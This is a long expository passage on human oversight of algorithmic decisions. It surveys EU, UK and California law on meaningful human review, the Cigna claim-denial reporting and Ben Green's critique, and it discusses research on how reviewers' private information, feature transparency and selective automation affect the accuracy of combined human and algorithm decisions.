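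Otherwise, the Court reasoned, people would fall into a gap between the bank, which makes the decision but can't explain the score, and the agency, which could explain the score but has made no decision. Under the judgment, a bank clerk's signature does not settle whether a human decided. The Court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply, though the German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. A lender whose staff often depart from the score would have a better argument that they decide for themselves.

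In the second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't use it. The company could instead tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result. If it claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against her interest in an explanation.

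That judgment gives rights to the affected person and does not directly instruct reviewers, but an explanation that she can use can also help a reviewer. If bank staff know that one unpaid bill led to a refusal, they can check whether the customer ever owed the money.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies even when a person makes the final decision. It covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, lending, public benefits, policing and courts. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's "capacities and limitations", stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the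 necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that the EU had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaces it with four looser articles. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations have more freedom to make such decisions, but they must inform the person, let her make representations, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The ICO describes the change as "from a prohibition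 with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision Making Guidance*). *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026) dates the new rules from 5 February 2026.

The Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined. It does require organisations to consider how far a decision rests on profiling, and ministers can specify cases that do or do not count as meaningful. Parliament set a lower bar for the intelligence services, whose decisions are entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Under that wording, a decision would not be entirely automated if an officer had the opportunity but never used it.

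The ICO is stricter with employers. In *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, it asks whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, with the "authority, discretion and competence to alter it". Most of the employers it dealt with thought they met this standard because a manager looked at the scores and chose the candidates, but the ICO concluded from their evidence that many decisions were solely automated in practice.

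An ICO case study describes a tool that marks job applicants red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but he concentrates on the green applicants, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as automated decisions even though the manager clicked the button. So a round of hiring can include automated rejections although a person chooses who gets the job.

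The ICO also rejects the argument that designing or configuring the scoring counts as human involvement, because the people who do this work do it before anyone applies and cannot change the decision about a particular applicant. Good system validation therefore does not make an automated decision a human one under UK law. An employer may still follow the first view and let the scores decide, as long as it says so and gives applicants the safeguards.

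The ICO published more general draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March and took comments until 29 May. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final version was due in the summer and a statutory code, which courts would have to take into account, was not expected to take effect before 2027.

### How far the rules go

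| Rule | What the reviewer must understand | What else she must consider | What authority she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption for medical software | "The basis" of the recommendation, including its inputs, method, data and test results | The patient's own details, including missing or unexpected inputs | The freedom to decide on her own judgement, without relying "primarily" on the software |
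| California privacy rules | How to "interpret and use" the output | Any other information "relevant to make or change the decision" | Authority "to make or change the decision" |
| EU GDPR, Article 22, as regulators read it | Enough to weigh up and interpret the recommendation | "All the relevant data" | "Authority and competence" to go against the recommendation |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The system's "capacities and limitations", and how to interpret its output | The danger of over-reliance; the article lists no other evidence | The power to "disregard, override or reverse the output" |
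| UK data protection law, as the ICO reads it | Enough to judge whether the automated result is appropriate | No fixed list; in the ICO's example, the applicant's answers and CV | "Authority, discretion and competence to alter" the decision |

These legal rules fall short of the full second view. They require that a reviewer understand what the output means, compare it with other evidence, and be free to disagree, but not that she test the training data or recalculate the weights. Most of them don't strictly require a review in every case. In California and the UK, an organisation can often do without one if it accepts other duties, and an American software developer can submit to device regulation instead. The AI Act comes closest to a general requirement, but it requires only that people be able to step in, not that they examine the reasons for each recommendation.

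None of these laws covers the Allegheny hotline, but applying them there would change a good deal. Under California's three conditions, a screener who believes that the score predicts harm, when it predicts removal, does not know how to interpret it. She has relevant information, since she knows that the father has moved out, but she can't change the default herself. Her supervisor has that authority but did not take the call. The county would meet the conditions only if the supervisor understood the score and heard what the screener knew, or if the screener understood the score and could decide alone.

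### A review of 1.2 seconds

The best-known example of a review in name only comes from health insurance. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported for ProPublica and the Capitol Forum that doctors at Cigna, a large American insurer, had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program compared each test or procedure with the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If the two did not match, a doctor could sign the refusal without opening the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said that signing fifty refusals took ten seconds.

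Reviewing 300,000 claims takes doctors 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each. At five minutes each, it would take 25,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 70 doctors for the two months. An organisation that promises to examine every case will break that promise unless it finds staff on that scale or reduces the number of cases.

Cigna disputed the reporting. It said that the program was simple sorting software, not AI, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. Patients sued in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, including one that Cigna had broken the terms of its own plans, which left decisions about medical necessity to a medical director. The ruling did not settle how the doctors had worked, because at that stage a judge decides only whether the alleged conduct,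 if it happened, would break the law.

The program matched codes and did not estimate a risk, so the case is poor evidence of how people treat scores. It does show that a doctor's signature is little proof that the doctor read the file. A supporter of the first view might add that if the list of diagnoses was sound, reading the files would have gained little. But then Cigna could have told patients that a computer had refused their claims. A doctor's name on a refusal suggests that someone has considered the patient's case, which may discourage the patient from appealing. According to the reporters, Cigna had estimated that only about 5 percent of patients would appeal these refusals.

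### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, thinks rules requiring human oversight invite this kind of failure. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, some emphasize officials' freedom to disagree, and some require meaningful human involvement. Green argues that all these policies give people a task they can't perform. In the studies he reviews, people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. They follow bad advice and reject good advice, and explanations don't reliably help them.

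Second, he argues that such rules make flawed tools look acceptable. An agency that would never let a doubtful model decide alone can adopt it once an official has to approve the result. If the model then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

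A Wisconsin case illustrates Green's point. A judge sentenced Eric Loomis with the help of COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the score's weights because its maker kept them secret. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court let judges keep using such scores, partly because judges were free to disagree with them, and ordered that future reports carry written warnings about the tool's limits. But knowing that the weights are secret does not help a judge tell whether the score is wrong for a particular defendant.

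Defenders of the newer rules reply that Green is describing bad oversight, which those rules forbid. The AI Act requires reviewers to have training, authority and support. California's regulator says they must have enough time for their analysis, and the ICO doesn't accept a cursory review. A doctor who signs fifty refusals in ten seconds would fail every test in the table. Defenders therefore see Cigna's practice as a reason to enforce these standards rather than abandon them.

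The reply is right that a regulator needs a standard before it can punish an empty review, but none of the five rules sets a minimum review time or a maximum caseload. It is also hard to tell from outside whether a review is real. If reviewers accept 99 percent of recommendations, they may be careless, or the system may nearly always be right. A regulator can count overrides and measure how long a file stays open, but neither figure shows whether reviewers disagreed in the right cases. More training and time would answer Green's objection only if experiments showed that they made people better at finding errors.

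Most of these laws also give organisations that want to save money a reason to look for the cheapest review a regulator will accept. In California and the UK, a business that can show human involvement avoids some or all of the duties that come with automated decisions, and the American exemption lets software avoid device regulation because a clinician could check it. The AI Act is better designed in this respect because it requires human oversight in addition to data quality and accuracy.

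Green argues that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its reviewers can do what the policy requires. The public should then be able to examine that justification and approve or reject it. The FDA already does something similar for urgent decisions, where it assumes that a clinician can't review the software's advice in time and regulates the software instead. A child protection agency could gather this evidence by mixing cases with known mistakes in with real ones and counting how many of those mistakes its screeners catch.

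Green's evidence mostly concerns whether people improve decisions, and it doesn't refute all of the second view. Even if screeners were poor at correcting scores, the father would still need an official who could tell him why the county came to his door and listen when he says that he no longer lives there. She would need to know which facts the decision relied on and have the power to change it when one of them is false, but she would not have to second-guess every score.

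## Third view: check what the model could not see

If the father tells the screener that he has moved out, she learns a fact that the model may not have. If she decides that his old jail sentence should count for less, she is only disagreeing with the weight the model gives to a fact it already uses. Supporters of the third view want reviewers to act on the news that he has left, and to leave the weight of the jail sentence to the developers. They want a reviewer to ask, before she accepts a score, whether she knows something relevant that the model does not use.

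Like supporters of the first view, supporters of this view think a formula combines its own inputs better than a person does. But they have reviewers look for a broken leg in every review, without limiting the search to exceptions an agency listed in advance. The reviewer needs to know which inputs the model uses but not how it weighs them, so she has less to understand than under the second view. She also checks for false records, since she may know that the jail sentence in the father's file belongs to another man, which the model has no way to detect.

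### A habit of averaging

The case for asking this question explicitly depends on what people do when nobody asks it. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2025) proposes that people who see an algorithm's prediction average it with their own, giving their own guess about the same weight every time. The paper calls this naïve advice weighting. Averaging is sensible when two forecasters have the same information and make unrelated mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel. It works less well when one forecaster only sometimes knows something decisive, because the right weight then changes from case to case.

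The researchers' equation for the demand for a product shows the difficulty:

Y = 131 + 1.6 × (public feature) + 0.75 × (private feature)

The person and the algorithm both see the public feature, but only the person sees the private one. Suppose the public feature is 50. The algorithm leaves out the last term and predicts 131 + 80 = 211. Suppose also, for illustration, that the person's guess is always 20 too low and she gives it half the weight.

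| | Private feature is 100 | Private feature is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| True demand | 286 | 218.5 |
| Algorithm's prediction (error) | 211 (75) | 211 (7.5) |
| Person's own guess (error) | 266 (20) | 198.5 (20) |
| Average of the two (error) | 238.5 (47.5) | 204.75 (13.75) |

When the private feature is 100, she has relied on the algorithm too much and would have done much better to trust herself. When it is 10, she has relied on the algorithm too little and would have done better to accept its figure. Both mistakes come from the same habit, so a manager who told her to trust the algorithm more would reduce her error on the second product and increase it on the first.

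The example slightly understates the benefit of averaging, because both forecasts are too low. If she guessed 20 too high instead, the average for the second product would miss by only 6.25, less than either forecast alone. For the first product, it would still miss by 27.5, more than her own guess. So averaging can help when her private information matters little, but it discards much of that information when it matters a lot.

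Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the idea in an online experiment in which people saw an algorithm's demand predictions for 20 products and then made their own. Participants tended to give the algorithm's predictions the same weight for every product. This raised prediction error by 20 to 61 percent when private information was valuable for only some products. The task was artificial, and the private feature did affect demand, so the experiment shows that people can use good private information badly but doesn't show how often reviewers in real jobs have such information.

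### Telling people what the model uses

A reviewer can't tell what a model leaves out unless she knows what it takes into account. In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues tested feature transparency by telling participants which inputs the algorithm used, but not how it reached its predictions. Participants' error fell by 25 percent because they became better at judging when to depart from the algorithm and by how much.

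This remedy takes less work than explaining a model's calculations, and the Allegheny hotline could adopt it. A screener who saw a list of inputs could stop worrying about whether the tool had included the earlier reports and think about what the school told her. But the county's model has 126 inputs, compared with two in the demand equation, and a screener couldn't read through them all during a call. The county would probably have to group them, or list the facts that screeners often raise but the model leaves out.

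Even with a list, people can count the same evidence twice, because a fact missing from the list may be closely related to something on it. For example, a screener who hears that a family is short of money may be hearing about a hardship that the model already picks up from Medicaid records. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study the effects of this double counting in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*.

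### Asking only for the adjustment

Even with feature transparency, a person still has to combine her guess with the algorithm's prediction. In a third experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues tried to stop people from averaging the two. They steered participants towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, and prediction error fell by 34 percent.

Ibrahim, Kim and Tong had already suggested building this into the question that people answer. People are usually asked for a direct forecast, such as how much demand they expect. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, they propose asking instead for a private information adjustment, the amount by which the algorithm should change its forecast to account for what the person knows and the algorithm doesn't use. The algorithm then uses the answer as another input, so the person no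 longer has to decide how much weight to give her own judgment.

The new question removes some of the noise from the person's answer. Someone who gives a direct forecast can misjudge the public feature as well as the private one. Call her random error on the public feature u and her random error on the private feature v. Once the algorithm subtracts what it already knows from her forecast, this remains:

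0.75 × (private feature) + u + v

If she gives only the adjustment, u disappears:

0.75 × (private feature) + v

Suppose, with invented numbers, that u and v are unrelated and have standard deviations of 12 and 5. The combined error in her direct forecast has a standard deviation of 13, because 12² + 5² = 13², while the error in her adjustment has a standard deviation of only 5. If the figures were reversed, the adjustment would barely help, since its error would be 12 against 13. The researchers prove that, in general, the gain grows with the random error people make on information the algorithm already has and shrinks with the random error they make on their private information. There is no gain for a perfectly consistent forecaster, even one who is always 20 too low, because the algorithm can learn to add 20. Experiments with students and with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website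 for small paid tasks, supported these predictions.

The researchers' question is harder to answer than it sounds because the person has to know what the model already assumes about the private feature. In the demand example, the algorithm treats that feature as zero. A real model fitted to past sales would include the feature's average effect in its predictions. If the private feature averaged 20 and had no connection with the public one, such a model would predict 226 for this product instead of 211. The person should then adjust only for how far the product's private feature is from that average, adding 60 instead of 75 if it is 100, and subtracting 7.5 if it is 10.

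The same applies to the hotline. In some past families with records like these, the father had left or a grandmother had moved in, so the model's estimate already reflects how often that happened and what usually followed. The screener should therefore lower the estimate only by as much as this household is safer than a typical one with the same records. She has probably never thought about a family this way, and the county would have to train her.

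California's rules require the reviewer to have the authority to make or change the decision. She doesn't have that authority if she only types in an adjustment and the software produces the final answer. An agency could solve this by showing her the revised score and letting her reject it, although she might then start averaging again.

### When manual adjustments improve a forecast

For decades, many companies have used software to forecast demand for each product and let planners change the figure if they expect something unusual, such as a sales promotion. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four such companies. In three of the four, the planners' changes made the forecasts more accurate on average. That is a better record than clinicians had in the studies Meehl reviewed,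 perhaps because planners often have specific information that could not have been in the software, and soon find out whether they were right.

But the effect varied widely with the size and direction of the adjustment. Big adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often made it worse. Planners usually have a specific reason for changing a forecast a lot, but may only be tinkering when they change it slightly. Reductions were also much more likely to help than increases. Increases were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic about sales.

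Both findings suggest checks an agency could run on its own reviewers. It could ask them how far they would move a score, and examine whether small changes help. It could also compare increases with decreases, since a screener who fears missing an injured child may raise scores too readily, as planners did with sales. The parallel is loose, because a company can count its sales every month, while a county has to wait years to learn what happened to a child.

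### Patients with identical inputs

An agency that wants to rely on its staff's private information should first find out whether they have any, which it can't do by comparing their accuracy with the model's. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an outcome depends on two quantities. The algorithm has the exact value of one and no information about the other. The expert sees only whether each is high or low, and her judgement is erratic. The algorithm may be far more accurate, yet the expert still has information about the second quantity that no algorithm could supply without data on it.

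Alur and colleagues therefore compare cases that look the same to the algorithm. Let X be the inputs, Y the outcome and Ŷ the expert's prediction. If the expert adds nothing, then:

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

If an expert uses only the model's inputs, the expert's predictions will have no connection with what happens among cases where those inputs are the same. If the data show a connection, the expert must be using something else.

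The researchers tried the test on 3,617 patients who came to the emergency rooms of three American hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, estimates a patient's risk from nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. It doesn't include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make bleeding worse, but a doctor can ask about them. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. For patients sent home, they checked whether the patient died or came back to hospital within 30 days.

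On accuracy alone, the doctors looked no better than the formula. They admitted 86 percent of patients, although only about 42 percent had one of these bad outcomes. Of their decisions, 55 percent were correct, compared with 60 percent if they had simply admitted everyone with a score above 1. That rule would also have admitted 98 percent of the patients with bad outcomes, while the doctors admitted 99 percent.

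The researchers paired patients who had identical values for all nine inputs. They then swapped the doctors' decisions within randomly chosen pairs, counted the mistakes, and repeated this 1,000 times. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the nine inputs, the swaps should have removed about as many mistakes as they added. Of 1,000 pairs, a swap would change the number of mistakes in 44, adding mistakes in 42 and removing them in two. A split this uneven would almost never happen by chance.

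The test is very strong evidence that the doctors knew something the formula did not use, but this visibly mattered for only a small number of patients. In the other 956 pairs, both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome, so swapping made no difference. The test doesn't show what the doctors knew. It could have been the blood thinners or how ill the patient looked.

### Where the extra information lies

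The test needs pairs of identical cases, and these soon run out as a model uses more inputs. Even with nine inputs, 2,893 of these patients fell into 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, get round this by grouping patients who are not identical but whom no model of a chosen kind can usefully tell apart. Formally, a group S is indistinguishable if every model f of that kind satisfies:

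|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

The covariance measures how much the model's predictions and the outcomes rise and fall together, and α is a small number. Within such a group, the model's predictions barely help to identify who is in danger.

An expert may still be able to distinguish between patients whom a model cannot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of the 100 patients in a group need to be in hospital, and no model can distinguish them from the other 60. A doctor admits 50 of the 100, and 30 of those 50 need to be there. The risk is therefore 60 percent among the patients she admits and 20 percent among the rest. If the hospital used those two figures as its risk estimates, instead of 40 percent for everyone, the average squared error would fall from 0.24 to 0.20.

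The researchers sorted the bleeding patients into seven groups, using simple decision trees as the models. Doctors' decisions were still related to outcomes within these groups, but more strongly in some than in others. In the highest-risk group, doctors admitted everyone, so their decisions did not distinguish between patients. Adding the doctors' judgement to the predictions in all seven groups reduced the average squared error on 724 further patients from 0.1442 to 0.1362, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Reviewers can have information that a model lacks, yet improve its accuracy very little when an organisation uses their judgement in every case.

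The researchers also looked at rules that leave some groups to the doctor and treat everyone in each remaining group alike. One rule left doctors only the group where their judgement added most. It decided 86 percent of cases automatically and, among patients who did not need admission, reduced the share admitted from 77.0 to 53.6 percent. But it caught 97.4 percent of the patients in danger, and medical guidelines call for at least 99 percent. The researchers had compared all 2,187 possible rules on the same 724 patients before highlighting this one, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new patients.

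The third view's question, whether the reviewer knows anything the model did not use, is too narrow when a person can find things in an image or a piece of text that the model misses. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), by Alur, Raghavan and Shah, compared radiologists' readings of chest X-rays with those of eight algorithms from a public competition. The radiologists did not consistently beat the algorithms on average, but their readings added information about a group of nearly 30 percent of patients whom the algorithms could not tell apart. The radiologists had seen only the X-rays, so they would have had to answer no to the third view's question. The question suits a model like Allegheny's better, because a screener has no special skill at reading a column of 126 numbers.

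### Advice that changes the outcome

These tests treat the expert's decision as a prediction, but reviewers often intervene as well as predict. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied advisers at Georgia State University who used software that flags students at risk of failing. Over four years, five advisers held 5,269 meetings with students and recorded which of 20 kinds of help they gave. For five kinds of help, the researchers found a link between who received it and how students later did, even after accounting for the data an algorithm could have used. The advisers' notes mentioned money troubles, career plans and family circumstances. The researchers estimate that such knowledge plausibly helped advisers aim about two-thirds of their interventions at the right students.

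Passing the test is necessary for this kind of expertise but does not prove it. An adviser may notice that some students are in trouble and send them to a tutor, and they may still fail. The data would then show a link between tutoring and failure, which is evidence that the adviser saw the trouble but not that the tutor helped. Schechtman and colleagues prove that no number of such records can settle the question.

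The hotline has the same problem. If a screener sends an investigator to a family, the county is more likely to find a reason to remove the child, so her decision helps make her prediction come true. Alur and colleagues warn that their test does not account for this. For a fairer test, the county could ask screeners to write down how much danger they see before anyone decides, and keep their answers from investigators. It could then check whether, among families with the same score and the same decision, children came to harm more often when screeners had seen more danger.

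### Impressions that feel like information

The main objection to the third view is that people can't tell private information from irrelevant impressions. In *Belief in the Unstructured Interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) asked students to predict other students' grades from useful facts, such as earlier grades, and in some cases from an interview as well. Some interviewees secretly chose their answers by a random rule. The interviewers formed impressions from the random answers just as confidently as from real ones, and their predictions were worse with an interview than without. The same problem may explain why experts did worse relative to formulas when they had interviewed the person.

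These interviewers could have sincerely answered yes to the third view's question. Their impressions were not in any grade record, so a list of the model's inputs would not have stopped them either. With feature transparency, a reviewer can learn that the model does not use a fact, but not whether that fact helps predict the outcome.

People sometimes don't know what has influenced them. Alur and colleagues cite a study by Eren and Mocan, who found that judges gave longer sentences to young offenders after Louisiana State University's football team unexpectedly lost. No judge would have written down the football result as a reason, and some could surely have found a respectable one in the file.

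Supporters of the third view can answer that irrelevant impressions also affect reviewers who average and those who go through all the reasons for a score. A reviewer who answers the narrower question must at least name a fact that someone else can check. This requirement seems to discourage needless changes. *Improving the Voluntary Integration of Statistical Forecasts and Judgment* (Goodwin, 2000) reports an experiment in which people changed reliable forecasts less often when they had to explicitly request the change and give a reason. Under such a rule, a hotline reviewer could change a score because "the father has moved out", once someone had confirmed it, but not because "I didn't like the sound of the mother".

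The indistinguishability test is a second answer, since a mood after a football match has no connection with how a young person later behaves. If judges departed from a score only because of such moods, their departures would look like noise and the test would find no expertise. But the test evaluates a whole staff over many cases, so a screener can't use it to learn whether the thought she is having now is information or noise. It also needs a lot of data. When the emergency-room researchers used only 100 pairs of patients, just six pairs were informative, and the result was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

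Particular facts are more useful to an agency than its staff's overall judgement, because it can record and test them. If the county recorded each time a screener reported that a grandmother had moved in, it could eventually see whether children in those families came to less harm than the score implied. If they did, the developers could add the fact to the model, and screeners would no longer have to raise it. Reviewers would still have to catch the true broken-leg cases, where the facts are too rare for anyone to measure their effect.

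## Fourth view: review only the cases where review pays

Even the third view's short question takes time. A screener who answers it for every family, by comparing what she knows with a list of inputs, has less time for the families where her answer could change something. Each review also gives her a chance to overturn a correct recommendation. Supporters of the fourth view therefore want an agency to let the recommendation stand wherever a review would probably do more harm than good, and to have its staff concentrate on the rest.

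### When a review is worth its cost

Let q be the chance that a recommendation is wrong. If it is wrong, a reviewer corrects it with chance d, and the correction avoids a loss of L. On average, then, reviewing the case saves q·d·L. But the recommendation is right with chance 1 − q, and the reviewer may overturn it anyway, with chance f, which causes a loss of M. The average damage is (1 − q)·f·M. If c is the cost of the reviewer's time, the agency should review the case when:

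q·d·L − (1 − q)·f·M > c

In an invented example, a reviewer corrects 60 percent of wrong recommendations and overturns 4 percent of right ones. Leaving a wrong recommendation in place or overturning a right one costs 200 units, and a review costs 5. Review is then worthwhile only if q is above about 10 percent. At q = 5 percent, she saves 6 units on average by correcting errors and loses 7.6 by creating them, so her review does harm even if her time is not counted. The losses are larger because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones nineteen to one, while she is only fifteen times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one.

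Whether review is worthwhile depends heavily on the losses. If a wrong recommendation would leave a child in danger, and the loss from missing it is 2,000 units instead of 200, the same reviewer is worth using whenever q is above about 1 percent. An agency that follows the rule may therefore review nearly all its low scores and few of its high ones.

The county can't calculate q from the hotline score, because a recommendation to investigate can be right even if the child is never removed from the family. The county would have to find out how often a careful review improves the decision, separately for different kinds of cases.

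It would also have to measure d and f, which vary a great deal. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) brings together seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave their own answer, saw an AI system's answer, and then made a final decision. In a study of knee scans, radiologists made the right final decision in 203 of the 306 cases where the AI was wrong, so d was about 0.66. But they made the wrong one in 249 of the 1,242 cases where the AI was right, so f was about 0.20. Overall, their review lowered accuracy from 80 percent for the AI alone to 77 percent.

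Endoscopists who judged videos of growths in the bowel caught a smaller share of the AI's errors than the radiologists did, correcting 1,199 of 2,865 (d is about 0.42). But they changed only 424 of its 7,715 right answers to wrong ones, or about 5 percent, so accuracy rose from 73 to 80 percent. An agency that tested its reviewers only on the share of errors they caught would have preferred the radiologists.

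### Professionals with AI against AI alone

Most earlier research found that complementarity, where a person with an AI system does better than either does alone, is rare. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) reports that most studies in a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone did not find it. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) reports that in an older review by Hemmer and colleagues, the person with the algorithm performed best in only 16 of 53 articles.

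The seven clinical studies fit this pattern:

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Endoscopy, severity of colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Endoscopy, bowel growths | 77% | 73% | 80% |

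In all seven studies, clinicians did better with the AI than without it, but they beat the AI alone only in the three where they had started out at least as accurate as it was. Campagner and colleagues suggest that a much stronger AI discourages people from correcting it, but the counts suggest a different problem. In each of the other four studies, clinicians usually kept their first answer when they were right and the AI was wrong, but also when they were wrong and the AI was right. In the knee study, they kept their wrong answer in 238 of the 284 cases where the AI was right.

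The comparison dates from 2026 but reuses older studies. Five of the seven used a simulated AI, including all four where the AI alone did best, and clinicians may treat a real system with a track record differently. Still, if a hospital's AI outperforms its doctors, the table is some reason not to have them review every answer. It doesn't show that the hospital should end review altogether, because the averages don't show the cases where a doctor helps.

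### Automating the confident cases

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky looked for those cases in a fact-checking experiment, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025; most fully in the August 2026 version). People recruited online judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without web access, supplied a probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated these probabilities.

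In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. The researchers used the results to estimate V(x), the share of correct answers people give when they see a probability of x. If the AI decides alone, its share of correct answers is the larger of x and 1 − x, so a person should decide only when V(x) is higher than that. This is the review rule with equal losses and free reviews, because the share of correct answers after a review is (1 − q)(1 − f) + q·d, which exceeds 1 − q only if q·d exceeds (1 − q)·f.

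| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone correct | Person who sees the probability correct (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when its probability was between 33 and 69 percent. Outside that range, they would have made fewer mistakes by copying it.

In the second stage, in September 2024, new participants judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five arrangements. In two of these, the AI alone decided the statements on which it was confident, meaning its probability was far from 50 percent. If the AI had decided every statement, it would have been right 73.3 percent of the time.

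| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| Person decides everything without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| Person decides everything and sees the probability | 72.3% |
| Person decides everything and sees one of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases; person decides the rest without its probability for each one | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases; person decides the rest and sees the probability | 74.9% |

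The difference between the last two rows is too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly all the gain therefore came from deciding who should handle each statement, rather than from helping people with the statements they received. The researchers also calculated that the best possible way of combining participants' answers with the AI's probabilities would have been right 75.3 percent of the time.

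Selective automation was only 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone. The time saved may matter more to a busy agency. When people decided every case and saw the AI's probability, they spent about 45 seconds on each statement. Automating the high-confidence cases cut the average across all statements to about 20 seconds, or 16 if people did not see the probabilities.

People did badly on the confident cases mainly because they were too sure of themselves and so gave the AI too little weight. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 percent were true. They also spent less time on these cases, but the researchers estimate that this made their own information only slightly worse. Correcting their overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. An earlier experiment with radiologists found the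 reverse. An agency could try to compensate by showing people exaggerated probabilities, but the researchers warn that this may stop working once people notice.

These participants were not professionals, and the experiment treated both kinds of error as equally bad. A child protection agency that copied the cut-offs of 33 and 69 percent would be assuming that a needless investigation is as harmful as a missed case of abuse. Instead, it would have to estimate its own V and weigh the two kinds of error. In some settings, the law also restricts decisions that nobody reviews. If a person must always decide, the results support showing the AI's probability, and a simple three-level signal did as well as the exact figure.

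Fewer cases are also worth sending to people as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model, and gave it web access. It was right 86.4 percent of the time. The rule would still send people 13.9 percent of the statements, compared with 45.5 percent for GPT-4o, but the gain over full automation would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. If people saw the new model's probability and judged every statement themselves, they would be right only 83.0 percent of the time. These predictions are based on how people responded to GPT-4o in 2024, and people may give more weight to a model they know is very good.

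### Recommending selectively

An organisation that wants a person to make every decision can still choose the cases in which an algorithm offers a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess study a company whose algorithm can recommend that a manager hire an applicant, recommend against it, or give no recommendation. They assume that the manager either follows a recommendation or decides as she would have without it. A recommendation therefore helps only if she would otherwise have chosen wrongly and is willing to follow it.

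The algorithm with the most accurate recommendations therefore may not lead to the best decisions. Suppose it recommends hiring an applicant on good evidence, but the manager has learned something in the interview that makes him unsuitable. If she tends to follow recommendations, she may ignore what she learned and hire him. Without a recommendation, she would have turned him down. The company should therefore train the algorithm on managers' mistakes as well as applicants' later performance, and have it make recommendations only for the kinds of applicants that managers tend to misjudge.

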